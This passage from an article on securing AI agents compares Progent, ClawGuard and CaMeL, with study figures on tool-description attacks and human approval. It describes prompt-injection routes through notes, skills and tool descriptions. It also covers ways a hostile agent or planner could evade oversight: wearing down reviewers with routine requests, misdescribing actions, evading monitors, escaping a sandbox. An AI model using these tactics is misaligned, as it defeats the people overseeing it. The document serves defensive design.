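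The 1.0% figure doesn't cover calls like the one that deleted the budget. Shi and colleagues excluded attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, and removed two AgentDojo attacks that steered the agent to a different but legitimate hotel. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write.

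They also depend on who writes the policy. If the model is the attacker, its first policy can allow `delete_note` for every note number. All of Progent's automatic settings accept that policy without review, and the solver has no earlier policy to compare it with. The permitted set can only shrink from then on, but it already contains note 421. Progent also supports fixed rules written by people, and the model's policy can't override their prohibitions, so a fixed rule against deleting note 421 holds even if the model is hostile.

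Progent applies its rules to one call at a time, so they can't limit the total number of deletions, and the team needs a separate quota for that. When Progent blocks a call, its default message also includes the instruction to "try other tools or arguments". This helps an honest agent finish its work, but it encourages an agent determined to carry out the blocked action to look for a way around the rule.

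### ClawGuard's two sets of rules

*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two sets of rules. The operator writes a base set, which might block access to stored login keys and unknown network addresses. Before the agent uses any tool, its model proposes a second set for the task, which the user can edit. The base prohibitions always take priority. If neither set allows or blocks a call, the user decides.

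The tests used five recent models in the OpenClaw agent. Instructions planted in web pages and documents rarely worked on these models even without ClawGuard, which blocked nearly all of the attacks that would have worked. Instructions planted in tool descriptions or in skill files (reusable instructions that users install) worked much more often. The table shows the share of attacks that failed, averaged over the models.

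| Test set | Without ClawGuard | With ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|
| SkillInject | 56.7% | 86.7% |
| MCPTox | 62.1% | 89.5% |
| MCP Security Bench | 75.9% | 94.2% |

In these tests, the harness denied every request for approval, so the figures don't include mistakes by users. Under the same strict setting, agents kept 87.4% of their normal success on harmless tasks. With up to three approvals per task, they kept 95.1%.

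Zhao and colleagues describe six attacks that still got through. In one, a skill for reviewing websites included an instruction to skip the review for environmentally friendly sites and give them a high score. The agent produced a report, as the user had asked, and made no forbidden call. A rule about arguments can't detect a dishonest score unless some program can determine what the score should be.

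Weaker models also wrote less precise task rules and sometimes authorised malicious behaviour by mistake. A hostile model could do so on purpose. The user might notice when reviewing the rules, but if no one does, only the operator's base rules still limit the agent.

### CaMeL's plan and its data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the model that plans away from the data it hasn't yet seen. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in restricted Python. For the tidying task with one duplicate, it might write

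```
text = read_note("tidy-up.txt")
number = extract(text, "number of the duplicate note")
delete_note(number)
```

An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. For `extract`, it calls a second model that has no tools. A planted instruction in the note can make this second model return the wrong output but can't add a line to the program.

It can still change the number to 421. The interpreter therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it, and a policy checks those labels before each call. The policy for `delete_note` could accept only numbers that came from the user. It would then refuse both 421 and the correct number, 412, because both came from the note, so a person would have to confirm the deletion.

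The labels can also stop leaks that a sandbox permits. In an example from *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a sandbox allows email, so an agent can send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can block the message because the data's label doesn't include the recipient.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. But Shi and colleagues say that it makes agents less useful, and Zhao and colleagues consider it incompatible with agents that choose each call as they go. The second objection is serious for a coding agent, which can't plan a repair before it has read the error, but matters much less for routine work with known steps.

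If the second model is hostile, it can return a wrong number but can't remove the label that records the number's source. A hostile planner is more dangerous because it can write `delete_note(421)` directly into the plan. CaMeL trusts the plan and therefore any number written in it, so a policy based on the source of a value won't block the call.

Policies that don't depend on trusting the planner still work. For example, a rule that only project 7's members may receive its notes continues to apply, because the interpreter, not the planner, tracks where the text of each note goes. However, *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that Python features such as exceptions prevent strong guarantees about information flow, and a hostile planner could try to exploit this.

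### A valid path to the wrong file

An honest model can also choose a harmful value because a tool's description misleads it. In *Subverting Tool Arguments*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered tool descriptions but left the tools' code and schemas unchanged. In their example, a user asks for a summary of a report, and the agent passes the file tool the path to a login key. The path is valid, so the tool opens the file as designed.

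The table shows how often the agent used the attacker's value. The first column of results averages six models and counts only attacks that all five detectors missed. The second covers one model protected by those detectors and three other defences.

| Test set | Six models | One model, all defences |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Security Bench | 93.8% | 81.2% |
| MCP-SafetyBench | 81.5% | 66.7% |
| MCPTox | 63.8% | 50.7% |

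The paper's summary gives 95.3% for the first figure, but its results for the six models average 93.8%. The percentages in the first two rows are rough, since their increments suggest only 16 and 18 test cases. MCPTox is the hardest for the attacker because its users state the value they want, such as a particular file, but the attacks still succeeded in more than half of those cases.

Dai and colleagues also retrained a model to resist attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 84.4% to 37.8%, but the model's accuracy in choosing tools for ordinary requests also fell, from 93.3% to 78.0%.

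They attribute the failures to defences that ask a model whether a call looks legitimate. Enforcing a value rule doesn't require that judgement. If the user selected `reports/may.txt`, the harness can refuse every other path, regardless of what the description contains. The rule should come from the user's selection, because a model that writes rules may read the same descriptions as the agent. Progent's policy-writing model reads them, so an altered description could loosen even its first policy.

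### What a person can catch

A person who knows the request can recognise a wrong value that no general rule covers, but only if the approval prompt shows what the call will do. A prompt such as "Delete note 421?" gives the user too little information to judge. If the harness adds the note's title, the date of the last edit and the user's original words, the user can easily see the mistake. The harness should take these facts from the database rather than from the agent, since an adversarial agent could falsely describe the note as a duplicate.

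*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how knowing an agent's earlier actions affects reviewers' decisions. In one scenario, an agent is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. It copies the full invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

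| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

More information clearly helped. The gain from rearranging it is uncertain, because the range of plausible differences between the last two rows includes zero. Even with the best display, almost a quarter of the harmful requests got through.

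An agent that can keep asking is more likely to get a harmful request approved. If each request independently has a 24.2% chance of approval, a reviewer will approve at least one of five about 75% of the time. A reviewer who remembers the earlier refusals would do better, and the harness can help by stopping the task after two refusals.

But fatigue can make real reviewers less careful than the volunteers, who made only 12 decisions each and saw a harmful request half the time. A real reviewer may see hundreds of harmless requests in a row. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions had run with automatic approval, which some users switch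 on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. An adversarial agent can send routine requests until the reviewer stops reading, then send the harmful one.

Standing rules should reduce the number of prompts, but users may write rules that still require them to decide case by case. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's requests. One group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Their agents carried out 148 excessive actions, about 60% of those attempted, and users had approved 133 of them when asked. The share of excessive actions blocked was 20 percentage points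 higher among people who reviewed every action individually.

This doesn't mean fixed rules protect poorly, since only 15 of the 148 actions ran under an "allow" rule. A "never" rule would have blocked them all, along with some legitimate work. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that commercial agents often offer review by another model, which users barely control, as the only alternative to frequent prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a third approach, asking only about risky actions, but found no product that used it.

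Programs can also do some of the checking. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file and blocks calls that break the user's restriction. It records what the tools did and ignores the agent's account. Across two small models, it reduced the number of malicious runs that caused harm from 110 of 240 to 13, while the number of harmless runs completed fell from 214 to 206. Attacks designed to evade it lowered its detection rate for multi-step violations from 86% to 75%, so a hostile agent would probably get through more often.

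Human approval is therefore best kept for a few serious actions whose effects the reviewer can understand from the approval prompt. It is almost useless for a command that runs a long script, because the reviewer would have to read the script.

### Four tools and the effects that remain

One small harness can combine all these measures. Its agent has four tools and writes a monthly summary of project 7's notes, with some public background from the web. The table lists what an adversarial agent could still do with each tool.

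| Tool | Limits | Effects that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| `web_search` | 20 queries of at most 100 characters, all before the first note lookup | The search company receives up to 2,000 characters, including anything in the user's request |
| `lookup_note` | One note number per call, 50 calls, a database role that reads only project 7's notes | The agent reads any 50 of those notes, relevant or not |
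| `write_summary` | One plain-text file that only project 7's members can open, with earlier versions kept | The summary contains false statements or private text from the notes |
| `shell` | A new microVM with no network or credentials, destroyed after ten minutes | The agent does anything inside the microVM for ten minutes, or escapes through an unknown flaw |

`write_summary` takes only the text, and the harness chooses the file name. The file is plain text so that opening it doesn't load images or links that could send data out. The shell has no allowlist of command names because it can run arbitrary code. Its microVM runs on a machine that holds neither the other wrappers nor their credentials, because an escape could otherwise give the agent far more than the other three rows allow.

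The rows have to be judged together, because the model can carry text from any tool's results into any later tool's arguments. Without the rule about order, the agent could look up a note and put its contents into search queries. The harness prevents this by turning off `web_search` at the first lookup. This also stops the agent from searching for an unfamiliar term it finds in a note, even when it has a legitimate reason. A team that needs such searches has to add "the search company receives up to 2,000 characters of project 7's notes" to the table and decide whether that is acceptable.

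The same reasoning applies to the summary. The agent can copy a salary from a note into it, but the limit on readers keeps that salary within project 7. If the company publishes the summaries, anything in the 50 notes could become public, so a person has to read each summary before it goes out.

These limits don't depend on the model's honesty, but they can't ensure that the summary is true, because a rule that lets the agent write a summary also lets it write a wrong one. Somebody has to compare the important figures with the original notes before anyone acts on them.
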